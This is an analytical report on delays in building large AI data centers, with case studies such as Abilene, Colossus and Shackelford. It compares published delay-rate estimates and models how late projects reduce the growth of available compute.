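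Oracle's delivery figures suggest that even Epoch AI's revised date for the third and fourth buildings was slightly early. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Oracle as saying it delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene between June and August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. Oracle therefore delivered about 69,000 in the previous quarter, well short of the 100,000 that two buildings hold. Deliveries over the two quarters total about 200,000, enough for four buildings, which is consistent with Oracle's September statement that it had delivered six of the eight.

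Missing cooling equipment and unfinished interiors are a more likely cause of the delay at Abilene than its on-site power plant. In satellite images from March 2026, the plant looked complete, but the sixth building still had no chillers. Oracle has also described the plant as a backup to the grid. Cleanview nevertheless presents Abilene as a warning about on-site power plants, because Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which uses the grid, reached one gigawatt first.

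**Colossus.** xAI says it built its first Colossus site, in Memphis, in 122 days. In May 2024, The Information reported that Elon Musk wanted the machine running by autumn 2025. In early September 2024, Musk announced that it was online with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

xAI saved the most time by moving into a closed Electrolux appliance factory, which already had a roof, a floor and an electrical connection. The 122 days therefore leave out most of the steps that take up the first year elsewhere.

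The company also rented equipment it could not buy in time. Mobile gas turbines made up for the incomplete grid connection at the site, where the GPUs alone needed 70 megawatts. Musk later said the company had rented about a quarter of the country's mobile cooling equipment. If he was roughly right, only a few companies could have rented that much at the same time.

xAI also ran the turbines for about a year before it had an air permit, arguing that temporary machines did not need one. Residents and environmental groups objected, and the county permitted 15 turbines in July 2025. A builder that waited for the permit first would have lost most of the year that xAI gained.

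Colossus shows how fast a company can install chips once it has a building, power and cooling, but it is weak evidence of how long a campus on bare land will take. Colossus 2, xAI's later site, is better evidence that the company is fast, since Epoch AI described it in November 2026 as the world's largest AI data center.

### Did Oracle's sites slip to 2028?

On 12 December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028* (2025) attributes this to people familiar with the work, who blamed shortages of labor and materials but did not name the sites.

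Oracle denied the report. A spokesperson said there were no delays at any sites needed to meet its contractual obligations (Roytburg, 2025, *Oracle's collapsing stock*). Bloomberg's account could also be true. If the contract allowed delivery in 2028, Oracle could have pushed back an internal date by a year without breaking any commitment.

Oracle has since delivered capacity faster overall, despite shortages of labor and materials. In March 2026 it said it had handed over more than 400 megawatts in a quarter, 90% of it on or ahead of schedule (Fortune, 2026). Oracle has not published the schedule behind the 90% figure, and that schedule may include revised dates. By Oracle's account, it delivered almost three times as much capacity between June and August as in the quarter before.

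The sites due later fit Bloomberg's report better. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected that, apart from Abilene, all four unfinished campuses where Oracle will own the chips would be completed in the last quarter of 2028. One of them is Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus still waiting for power. In September, The Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* relayed a Bloomberg report that Oracle had sent the developer a notice that could let Oracle postpone rent if the site missed 2028. Oracle replied that such notices are common and do not establish a delay.

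Oracle never published a 2027 completion date for each campus, so a 2028 date doesn't prove a slip. OpenAI did say that two SoftBank sites, in Texas and Ohio, could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027, and Epoch AI now expects the larger one to finish at the end of 2028. Bloomberg's account is plausible, but public records don't show which Oracle sites were delayed or by how much.

### Why builders miss their dates

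Skilled labor is hard to add quickly. An electrician's or pipefitter's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so higher pay mostly moves workers from one site to another until more people finish training. At Abilene, Crusoe had about 2,000 people on site each day in March 2025 and expected to need nearly 5,000. Knuhtsen and colleagues mention inflated wages and on-site housing there. Builders can reduce the work left for on-site crews by having factories assemble whole electrical or cooling units.

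Late equipment caused the first slip at Nebius. Jonathan Koomey, a data center researcher whom Roytburg interviewed, said large transformers can take four to five years to arrive, well above Wood Mackenzie's average of about two and a half. A data center can still open on time with either wait if the owner orders early enough. Delays occur when a supplier misses its delivery date or a builder discovers late that it needs other equipment.

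New chips are a common reason to redesign a data center, as happened at Denton for the GB200 racks. Waiting for the chip design to be final before building would avoid the redesign, but the chips would then be ready before the building was.

A customer may also cancel an expansion if newer chips will be available by the time the site has power. In March 2026, OpenAI dropped a planned 600-megawatt expansion at Abilene. Tom's Hardware cites a report that power there was about a year away, by which time Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would be available. Financing talks had also failed. Microsoft then took over the adjacent site, where Crusoe expects to energize the first building in mid-2027.

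Weather delays outdoor work, as at Denton, and can also interrupt operations after a site opens. In Abilene's first winter, several buildings went offline for days when the cold disrupted the liquid cooling. The outage reduced the available computing power, as a schedule slip would have.

Local opposition mostly affects projects that have not started construction. Developers often withdraw a proposal before a vote they expect to lose and try another county. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills to temporarily freeze new permits, and at least four Indiana counties had adopted such freezes. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss the effect of the county freezes because those counties had no data centers. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban, which would have had little effect because the state had less than 5 megawatts planned.

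That argument was reasonable in June but is weaker now. Fortune reports that the governor-elect of Texas, where several of the largest campuses are under construction, promised a data center freeze before winning. New Mexico's next governor has also promised a pause. A freeze on new permits would probably not affect buildings that already have them, so it would reduce capacity later in the decade more than in 2027.

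### Experienced builders and newcomers

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that newcomers cause most of the delays because they don't allow enough time for ordinary problems. In February 2025, before it had secured many of its approvals, a new Texas developer called Cloudburst announced that it would have 50 megawatts running by the third quarter of 2026. It broke ground that November but had not started building the shell by June 2026.

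Large cloud companies keep land in several places, order transformers and switchgear before construction starts, and maintain ties with local officials. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water-reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it back to the city for $10 a year.

There are few figures to test the claim. In the six months to June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues changed their forecast of year-end capacity by about 1% for the data centers that large North American cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those that developers lease out. But the forecasts already discount dates that look too optimistic, so they could stay this stable even if builders missed their promised dates.

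The comparison is also unfair to newcomers because a new developer has to announce dates to attract customers and lenders. Amazon can build for its own use without announcing any, in which case nobody outside the company can measure a slip.

Newcomers can build quickly. Cleanview says that Crusoe built its first two Abilene buildings faster than any others it has measured, and xAI built Colossus quickly even though it had never built a data center before. Both had customers or owners willing to pay heavily for speed. Crusoe was slower on the next six buildings, which needed far more workers and equipment at once. A newcomer's speed on its first buildings is therefore a poor guide to when it will finish the whole campus.

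## How often data centers are late

Roughly a third to a half of the data center capacity announced for a given year misses its date. Committed capacity, which has land, power, permits or equipment orders in place, is probably late less often, perhaps 10 to 30% of the time, but nobody has measured this well. Published estimates differ mainly because analysts count different projects and define "late" differently.

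### What each estimate counted

The most widely quoted figures come from Sightline Climate (2026), which tracks 777 large data centers announced worldwide since 2024. SynMax, which monitors construction sites by satellite, made its own forecast for the United States in *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* (2026). It also supplied the data for an April 2026 Financial Times investigation, which Tom's Hardware summarized in *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). SemiAnalysis disputes the high estimates.

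| Estimate | What it covers | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, 2025 | 110 projects worldwide | Projects that missed their dates | 26% late, another 10% quietly rescheduled |
| Sightline Climate, forecast for 2026 | About 140 projects worldwide, 16 gigawatts | Capacity not open by the end of 2026 | 30 to 50% |
| SynMax, January forecast for 2026 | 22.6 gigawatts in the United States | Shortfall for the whole year | At least 4 gigawatts, or 18% |
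| SynMax data in the Financial Times, April 2026 | US projects due in 2026 | Projects at risk of being over three months late | Nearly 40% |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 | North American projects that SemiAnalysis considers realistic | Change in its own year-end forecast over six months | About 1% for large cloud companies' own sites, under 5% for rented ones |

Only the first row describes something that had already happened. About 40 of the 110 projects (36%) missed their original dates, counting those whose dates were quietly changed.

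It isn't clear whether the 26% refers to projects or to megawatts. Semafor gives it as a share of projects, but Sightline's own summary, *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), applies it to "expected capacity". OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) quotes both versions. The two shares would be equal only if the late projects were, on average, the same size as the others.

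Sightline's sample also leans toward projects with short schedules. It excludes projects announced before January 2024, so every project in it that was due in 2025 had less than two years between announcement and planned opening.

The forecast for 2026 is a judgment based partly on the 2025 record. In February, Wang reported that about 5 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction and 11 showed no visible work. Large data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so if those counts had included all construction under way, almost 70% of the capacity would have been late. Sightline forecast that 30 to 50% would be late, so it assumed that some builders would go unusually fast or had started without Sightline noticing.

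A project can miss its planned date and still finish in the year it was due. OpenAI's Abilene campus, for example, probably finished more than three months late but before the end of the year. This is one reason SynMax could expect an 18% shortfall for the year even though nearly 40% of projects were running late.

### Shackelford County from above

SynMax checks satellite images every week to find when crews clear the land and put up the first structures. It then calculates an earliest, a median and a latest completion date, based on how long earlier projects took to finish from the same stages. It compares these dates with the promised date, which it takes from companies' earnings guidance or from IIR Energy, an industry data firm.

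SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* gives the example of DC01, a building that was due on 30 June 2026. Crews had cleared the land in September 2025 and put up the first structures in March 2026, and SynMax's median estimate for completion was 20 April 2027. The method can also identify early projects. SynMax expected another building, due at the end of 2027, to be ready in May 2027.

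The best-known site in the Financial Times investigation is in Shackelford County, Texas, near Abilene. The developer Vantage is building ten data centers there with 1.4 gigawatts of capacity for Oracle, which will run them for OpenAI. In images from early April, SynMax saw six cleared plots, with construction on only one. It thought one building might be ready by the end of 2026 but considered 2027 more realistic.

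Particle.news' *Vantage Starts Construction on $25 Billion, 1.4-GW 'Frontier' AI Data Center Campus* gave the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the first building only, while Tom's Hardware gave it as the date for the whole campus. Comparing that original date with the state of all ten buildings makes the project look much further behind than it is.

Even the first building will almost certainly be late. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) found slightly more progress than SynMax had, with steel frames going up on three buildings by mid-April. But according to state filings, construction of the first building was due to finish in February 2027. Epoch AI added six months for installation and testing, so it expected the first building to be fully operational in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028.

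The first building slipped by about six weeks if "online" means construction is finished, and by more than seven months if it means the computers are running. A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (*Architectural Barriers Project Details Page*, 2026) lists a start date of September 2026 and a completion date of April 2028 for the eighth building.

The companies denied any delays. OpenAI said its data center program was "on schedule", and Oracle said each site for OpenAI was "moving forward on time". SB Energy said the same about its site in Milam County, Texas, where satellite images showed only one building under construction. But Oracle forecast its first delivery at Shackelford for 2027, which would be on time only if its contract with OpenAI allowed a later date than the one announced publicly.

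Satellite images show roofs and cooling equipment but not whether the computers inside are running, so SynMax flies drones with thermal cameras over some sites to look for heat. SynMax's model also relies on detecting cleared land, so it would not work well for a converted factory like xAI's first Colossus site. In one correction, SynMax said it had missed the start of construction at a site because the project covered much less ground than usual.

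Satellite images can expose false claims of progress. Cleanview, which tracks data centers, investigated a campus whose developer, Fermi America, said it had completed the first stage of construction. The images showed that none of the data center buildings had begun to go up.

### How "delayed" became "canceled"

Sightline's February forecast was about delays, and on the day it came out, Hiar (2026) added in *Data center construction delays grow* that some of the late projects "may never be built at all". Wang gave some support for this, telling Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. But Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations, about 1% of the projects it tracked, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

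On 1 April, Bloomberg used Sightline's American figures in an article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. About 12 gigawatts were due in the United States in 2026, of which 5 were under construction. Other outlets then made a secondary point of the article their headline and presented a forecast as fact. TechRadar's headline, for example, was *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*, but its text says only that the projects are "likely" to be delayed or canceled.

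*Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) applied Sightline's global forecast to the United States and reported that "another 16 GW" showed no clear progress, where Sightline had said 11 GW. Tech Jacks Solutions later relayed a claim from the insurer Allianz Trade that about half of the 12 GW "has been delayed or cancelled", as if this had already happened.

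In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) presented Sightline's February figures as a "recent market outlook" from Currence, the name Sightline adopted in June. The figures were the same 777 projects, 16 gigawatts, and 5 gigawatts under construction, so the article doesn't show how the forecast was turning out by midyear.

Some reporters got it right, including Denning (2026), who wrote in June in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* that perhaps half of the year's projects "won't arrive on time". He also cited Data Center Watch, a firm that tracks local opposition, which counted 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter. That is far more than Sightline's nine, but it combines delays with cancellations and does not show how many were due in 2026.

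### The denominator

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that the "half canceled" story was wrong from the start because Sightline had measured the wrong group of projects. They suspected that Sightline's database consists mainly of large, publicly announced projects, many of them speculative campuses from inexperienced developers. Sightline's description of the database partly supports this, because it includes only sites above 50 megawatts that developers have announced since 2024.

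SemiAnalysis also said that Sightline had missed most of the construction under way. By its count, the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves, not including other developers' projects. SemiAnalysis keeps most of the underlying data private, but some outside evidence supports its claim. *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026), published by the small news site WireByte, relayed an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that 12 of the 24 gigawatts planned in the United States for 2026 were under construction in June. Jefferies warned that the planned total counted some projects twice.

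Estimates of the American data center capacity due in 2026 vary widely. Sightline's total was 12 gigawatts, SynMax's was 22.6 and Jefferies' was 24. If 5 gigawatts were late, that would be 42% of Sightline's total but 21% of Jefferies'.

The third part of the objection is that some projects could never have met their dates. APR Energy was still looking for a developer and a customer in June 2025 when it announced a 400-megawatt campus in Texas, with a first phase due in early 2026. A project called Data City was supposed to deliver 300 megawatts in 2026 but showed no sign of construction. SemiAnalysis expects most such projects in 2028 or later, so it does not count them as late in 2026.

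Some databases record a whole campus under the date of its first phase, which can exaggerate delays. The developer Cloudburst promised 50 megawatts in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that had all 1,200 megawatts due that year. If the first phase is late, such a database would count 1,200 megawatts as delayed instead of 50.

The choice of projects changes the result. In an invented example, twenty data centers are due in the same year. Twelve are committed, and eight have only been announced.

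| Group | Projects due | Projects late | Megawatts due | Megawatts late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 12 | 2 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Announced only | 8 | 8 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| All | 20 | 10 | 4,000 | 2,200 |

Half of all announced projects are late, or 55% measured by megawatts. Among committed projects, only 17% are late, or 10% measured by megawatts.

All four rates are correct, and either megawatt rate gives the right forecast if you apply it to the right total. Taking 55% off all 4,000 megawatts leaves 1,800, and so does taking 10% off the committed 2,000. If you swap the rates, you get either 900 megawatts (55% off 2,000), which is half the true figure, or 3,600 (10% off 4,000), which is twice the true figure.

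The denominator problem therefore explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't prove that committed projects are on time. Knuhtsen and colleagues' strongest evidence is their stable year-end forecast, which doesn't measure actual deliveries. The forecast already allowed for some delays and may have missed others that nobody had noticed yet.

They also say they correctly predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026, but as of June, their number had only matched the company's own guidance. They don't give a reason to discount Sightline's figures for 2025, which show that more than a quarter of the projects missed their dates.

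Sightline, SynMax and SemiAnalysis all sell data center data, and each benefits if customers believe that public dates or rival estimates are unreliable. When Sightline became Currence, its founders advertised a product for telling real projects from press releases (Zou and Taylor, *The IPO boom is back, baby!*). SynMax's articles end with an invitation to request a demonstration. Outsiders can't check most of these companies' numbers, though the incentive to sell doesn't make the numbers wrong.

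### How 2026 is turning out

The best measurement so far, SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, covers the first half of 2026. It revisits a list from 8 September 2025 of 168 projects, totaling 11 gigawatts, that IIR Energy expected to be online by 30 June 2026. Only 5.5 gigawatts came online by then.

That is a high failure rate for dates less than ten months away, and some of those dates may already have been revisions of earlier ones. SynMax seems to have published the result shortly before the deadline, so it could have missed a few openings between publication and the deadline. SynMax also treats finished construction as nearly the same as being online, which may make some projects look earlier than they were.

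Projects with the least realistic dates missed them most often. Twelve projects had promised dates earlier than SynMax thought physically possible. Eleven of them missed, and the dates for all 12 moved by an average of 282 days. Of the 39 projects with possible but optimistic dates, 31 missed, and the average change was 106 days.

Projects with more realistic dates were late much less often. SynMax says that 7.5 of the 11 gigawatts had dates earlier than its median estimate, and that 5.2 of those were late. Of the remaining 3.5 gigawatts, only about 0.3, or 9%, can have been late. This calculation is rough because SynMax doesn't clearly define its categories and its totals don't add up exactly.

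The country still gained nearly as much capacity as the September database had listed. About 10 gigawatts came online by June, including 5.3 from projects that were not in the database. If every listed project had also been on time, the total would have been about 16 gigawatts. The delays affected half of the listed capacity but reduced the total by only about a third.

SynMax's figure also supports the complaint that Sightline's database is incomplete. Axios reports that Sightline counted nearly 6 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide in 2025. SynMax's figure for the United States alone is much higher, and smaller sites and a slightly different period cannot explain the whole difference.

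Epoch AI's site data show delays at very large campuses too. Amazon's New Carlisle campus and Abilene ran a few months late but delivered most of their capacity within 2026. Shackelford had no computing power online in July, and Project Jupiter still had no power in early December. These four are among the country's most closely watched sites, so they are not a representative sample.

Company results are less useful for measuring delays. Oracle's jump in deliveries between June and August shows that construction sped up but not whether it was on schedule. Owners also keep changing their dates. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) found in June that several projects were ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, but owners had deferred about 4.5 gigawatts to late 2027. Anyone who measures delays against the new dates will find fewer of them in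 2026.

So far, Sightline's range of 30 to 50% looks reasonable for announced capacity. SynMax's result is at the top of that range, but some of the projects that missed June will have opened by December, and Sightline would count those as on time. There is no evidence that developers canceled half of the year's capacity.

### The best-supported rates

The best estimate is that 35 to 50% of announced capacity misses a date set about a year ahead. The lower figure comes from Sightline's count for 2025 and the upper one from SynMax's for the first half of 2026. The rate could be higher than 50% if you measure from the first public date or include many speculative campuses.

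These rates apply to projects due soon and are too optimistic for the whole pipeline. Zou and Taylor expect that roughly half of announced American capacity will never be built. Fortune (2026) quotes an energy analyst as saying that only a third of the projects in a 241-gigawatt pipeline were under active development at the end of 2025. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that 90% of 583 projects announced in 2025 had not started construction by June 2026, though many were not due to start yet.

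The evidence on committed capacity is much weaker. Two figures suggest a low rate of delay, but both favor punctual projects. The rough 9% from SynMax's data covers only projects with realistic dates, and Oracle's claim that it delivered 90% of one quarter's capacity on or ahead of schedule leaves out anything it had not yet delivered.

Other evidence suggests that delays are more common. QTS, a large and experienced developer, publishes the status of its projects. Latitude Media reports that about a quarter of the nearly 5 gigawatts QTS had announced since January 2024 was still under construction after missing an end-of-2025 deadline. Some of the rest was probably not due yet, so the share of due capacity that was late may have been more than a quarter.

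Large cloud companies can be late too. In *PJM 2026 Vulcan Summer Analysis* (2026), SynMax predicted that 2.2 of the 5.6 gigawatts due by August 2026 in PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia, would probably miss their dates. Large cloud companies accounted for 5.3 of the 5.6 gigawatts, so at least 36% of their capacity would be late if the prediction was right. But this was only a forecast, and SynMax considered a delay "highly likely" for only 0.3 gigawatts.

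An estimate of 10 to 30% of committed capacity being late fits most of this evidence, though 5 to 40% is possible. Most of these delays probably last months rather than years, as at Abilene and New Carlisle. To narrow the range, someone would have to publish a list of committed projects with their first promised dates, keep every project on it, and check a year or two later which ones were running.

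## How project delays add up to missing compute

A data center needs many things to arrive on time, so it is often late even if each supplier is usually punctual. Total computing capacity falls behind by less than individual data centers do, because chips and customers can move to sites that are ready. If companies planned to double the world's capacity in a year and 30% of the additions were late, the total would be 15% below plan, or about three months behind. The growth rate falls only if delays or construction times keep getting longer.

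### One site

When one step can't start until another finishes, their delays add up. If the roof is two months late and the cooling equipment then takes three months longer to install than planned, the data center opens five months late. An owner can absorb some of the delay by leaving spare time in the schedule, as TSMC did at its first Arizona fab.

Other steps happen at the same time, and the site can't start until the slowest is finished. If the chips are on time, the building is two months late and the grid connection is five months late, the computers start five months late, even if the developer pays the builders to catch up.

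Suppose a site needs chips, a building, power and cooling equipment by a certain date, and each has an 80% chance of being on time. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are on time is:

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

The site will therefore probably be late, even though each item will probably be on time. The site is more likely to be on time if the four items tend to be late for the same reason, such as a local shortage of electricians. If they were always late together, its chance of being on time would be 80%.

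Waiting for the slowest item also makes the delay longer than the average delay of a single item. Suppose three deliveries are each equally likely to be on time, three months late or six months late. Each is three months late on average, but the last to arrive is five months late on average. A planner who allows only for the average delay of each delivery will set a date that is too early.

### Many sites

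Across many sites, chance delays average out. For example, 100 sites of 100 megawatts would provide 10 gigawatts if they all opened on time. If each has a 70% chance of doing so and their delays are independent, there is about a two-thirds chance that between 6.5 and 7.5 gigawatts will open on time. Having many sites makes the total easier to predict, but the expected total is still 7 gigawatts, not 10.

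Substitution can recover some of the missing 3 gigawatts. If a building is late, its owner can still start using the chips on time by sending them to another building with spare power and suitable cooling, or the customer can rent computers elsewhere.

If no building has spare power, the owner can replace older chips in a running data center, but this recovers much less compute. Based on the speeds and power use given earlier, replacing a gigawatt of Nvidia H100s with B200s adds only about 37% as much compute as filling a new one-gigawatt building with B200s. Many older buildings also can't cool the newest racks.

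SynMax found that in the first half of 2026, projects missing from the list it checked nearly made up for the late ones. Substitution may explain part of this, but many of the unlisted projects were probably under construction all along and didn't replace anything.

Averaging and substitution don't help much when one cause delays many sites at once. If high-bandwidth memory is scarce, finished data centers everywhere are short of chips, and moving customers between them doesn't produce more chips.

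### From missing gigawatts to months

Suppose companies have 10 gigawatts of data centers and plan to have 20 a year later. If 30% of the new capacity isn't ready by then, they will have 17 gigawatts, 15% below plan.

To turn this into a delay, assume that the plan was to grow at a steady percentage rate. Capacity after t months would then be 10 × 2^(t/12) gigawatts, which reaches 17 after:

12 × log₂(1.7) ≈ 9.2 months

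The companies have reached in twelve months what they planned to reach in 9.2, so they are about 2.8 months behind. Other shares of missing capacity give these results:

| Share of additions missing | Total at year end | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 gigawatts | 0.9 |
| 20% | 18 gigawatts | 1.8 |
| 30% | 17 gigawatts | 2.8 |
| 50% | 15 gigawatts | 5.0 |

When planned growth is faster, losing the same share of additions leaves the total further below plan but fewer months behind. If the plan was to grow 3.3-fold in the year, losing 30% of the additions would leave the total 21% below plan but only 2.4 months behind.

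How far behind the companies fall also depends on whether the late projects eventually open. If 30% of each year's additions are late but open during the following year, the companies stay 2.8 months behind. If owners instead cancel that 30% and nobody replaces it, the gap grows to 4.4 months after two years and 5.3 after three. It then levels off at about 6.2 months, when total compute is 30% below plan.

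The calculation is simpler if every project is late by the same amount. Capacity on any date is then what the plan promised for an earlier date. If s is the slip and d is the doubling time, both in months, the share of planned compute that is available is:

2^(−s/d)

With a doubling time of 12 months, a slip of 2.8 months gives 85%, as in the example above.

### How fast compute is doubling

Epoch AI published three doubling times in 2026. The table applies the formula to each of them.

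| What is doubling | Doubling time | Share of plan with a 3-month slip | 6-month slip | 12-month slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 7 months | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| Power capacity of the largest site | 10 months | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| Computing capacity of all AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 79% | 63% | 40% |

Epoch AI calculated the first figure in June from the sites that had held the record since August 2024. It corresponds to growth of 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI also ran simulations that varied the dates and capacities to allow for errors in them, and most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

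For power, Epoch AI estimates 10 months, with a range of 8 to 13. That estimate rests on only six records, two of which Amazon's New Carlisle campus set by beating its own earlier record.

Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. The two growth rates imply that compute per watt grows about 1.4 times a year. A building that opens six months late could have almost 20% more compute than planned if its owner fills it with newer chips. That makes up for part of the delay, but only after the building opens.

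The growth of the largest site is a poor guide to the growth of total compute. In late March 2026, the largest site was New Carlisle, with the equivalent of about 690,000 H100s. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so New Carlisle had only about 3% of the total. A delay there would have mattered to Anthropic, which uses the site, but would hardly have changed the world's supply.

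Another site can also take the record when the leading site is late. If New Carlisle's March expansion had slipped, xAI's Colossus 2 would have held the record in April with about 560,000 H100-equivalents, 19% below the actual record. The record would have stayed that low for several weeks, until Meta's Prometheus site nearly reached New Carlisle's level in mid-May.

Chip sales are the better measure of total compute. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Its January 2026 estimate was 3.3 times a year, but that average went back to 2022 and included the 2023 surge. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

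These figures count chips sold, not chips in use, so late buildings would affect them only when buyers cut their orders.

### Constant and growing delays

If every project is three months late, year after year, compute reaches each level three months later than planned but keeps growing at the same rate. A forecast that extrapolates from past growth already accounts for this, because past growth includes past delays. Adding the usual delay would count it twice. Only a forecast built from promised dates needs the full delay added.

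If delays keep getting longer, growth slows. When the slip increases by k months for every month that passes, the doubling time becomes:

d / (1 − k)

Suppose compute would double every nine months without delays, and the slip grows by three months a year, so k is 0.25. The doubling time becomes 12 months, and growth falls from 2.5 times a year to 2 times. After three years the slip is nine months, and the companies have half the compute they planned.

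It isn't clear whether delays are getting longer, but Epoch AI's power data give some reason to expect slower growth. Two expansions due by early 2027 are roughly on trend, but the three record sites projected for 2028 have only about half the power the trend predicts. A separate trend fitted to the projected sites has power doubling only about every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence because it rests on five projections, and someone may yet announce a larger site.

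The outlook for computing capacity was better. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but it thought two sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, would bring the capacity of the largest site back to trend by early 2028. The forecast therefore depends heavily on these two projects. If both were six months late, the largest site in mid-November 2027 would have 2 million H100-equivalents instead of 3.5 million.

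Construction itself may be speeding up. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that American data centers now take five months less to build once work on the site has begun. That figure excludes delays before construction, such as waiting for permits.

### Do larger projects take longer to plan and build?

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute growth will slow even if every project is on time. Their argument concerns lead time, the time from deciding to invest until the result can be used. A data center built on schedule in three years has no slip, but its investors still have to wait three years to see whether it pays off.

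Edelman and Ho think investors will not risk a thousandfold expansion all at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors will instead pay for a smaller expansion, see how much money it makes, and then decide on the next one. The larger the expansion, the longer they have to wait, because each increase in scale adds a slower kind of project:

| Main constraint | AI company's investment in compute | Lead time |
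|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investment rises about ten-thousandfold from the first row to the last, while lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly one year for every tenfold increase in investment.

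They apply this to OpenAI, which they estimated had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they estimate that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

The five-year delay is longer than the one-year rule seems to imply. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or about 1.8 tenfold steps. At 2.2-fold growth per year, that increase takes 5.3 years, until late 2030. Adding one year for each tenfold step moves the date to 2032 or early 2033.

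Edelman and Ho say that the extra lead times accumulate, but they give no formula. They may mean that investors wait for each expansion to finish before starting the next. The first tenfold expansion would then take one year longer than before and the second two years longer, for a total delay of about 2.6 years. With smaller expansions of 2.2 times each, investors would wait more often, and the delay would be almost six years. The 2035 date falls between the dates these two delays imply, so it depends heavily on how often investors wait.

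The article is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its main estimate is that lead times grow by a year for each tenfold increase, but near the end it says they might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months". With simple addition, eight months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in early 2032, and four months would put it in mid-2031. The direction of the argument is plausible, but 2035 is close to the latest date its assumptions support.

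Edelman and Ho mention several ways they could be wrong. Investors may find ways to judge returns before a project is finished, and companies can shorten lead times by spending more or by applying for permits before they have the money. But they may have missed other bottlenecks, such as the time needed to train workers. They also note that the argument applies to a company's total compute. A company could still make its training runs grow faster for a year or two by using a larger share of its chips for training.

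Another weakness is that an AI company doesn't have to wait the full lead time for a fab that is already under construction. TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction in October 2026, so part of the longest lead time in the table has already passed. The example of Meta's Hyperion site is also weaker now. The article said the site would be completed in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) now projects 2028, though that date could slip.

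So far, investors have been less cautious than the argument assumes. According to Epoch AI, American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%. In June, Epoch expected capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A study of Anthropic in August concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

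Companies that spend more than they earn have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings. Lenders may want evidence of returns sooner than a company spending its own profits would, so the caution that Edelman and Ho expect could still appear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes new estimates of the compute five leading developers use. Over the next few years, these estimates should show whether growth at individual companies is slowing.

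### How to discount a list of projects

Forecasts of next year's capacity usually start with a list of projects and their promised dates. The best way to correct those dates is to look at how often similar projects have been on time. The three most important factors are how far along the project is, who is building it and how far away the promised date is.

These ranges are rough judgments of the share of capacity likely to open by the promised date, based on the delay rates in the previous section.

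| Stage and builder | Due within a year | Due in two to three years |
|---|---|---|
| Under construction, experienced builder | 70–90% | 60–90% |
| Under construction, new builder | 50–80% | 40–80% |
| Announced, construction not started | 0–20% | 10–50% |

A project that hasn't started construction gets a higher figure if its planned date is later, because it still has time to start, but many such projects will never be built. SemiAnalysis says they often lack financing, a grid study and equipment orders, so a project that has all three should get a figure near the top of its range.

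For a site under construction, it helps to compare the promised date with how long similar buildings have taken. SynMax does this using 138 American projects. Nearly every project whose promised date SynMax considered physically impossible was late in the first half of 2026.

Suppose the 10 planned gigawatts in the earlier example consist of 6 under construction by experienced builders, 2 under construction by new builders, and 2 that are only announced. According to the table, 5.2 to 7.4 gigawatts would be ready on time. Total capacity would then be 15.2 to 17.4 gigawatts instead of 20, which is 2.4 to 4.8 months behind schedule.

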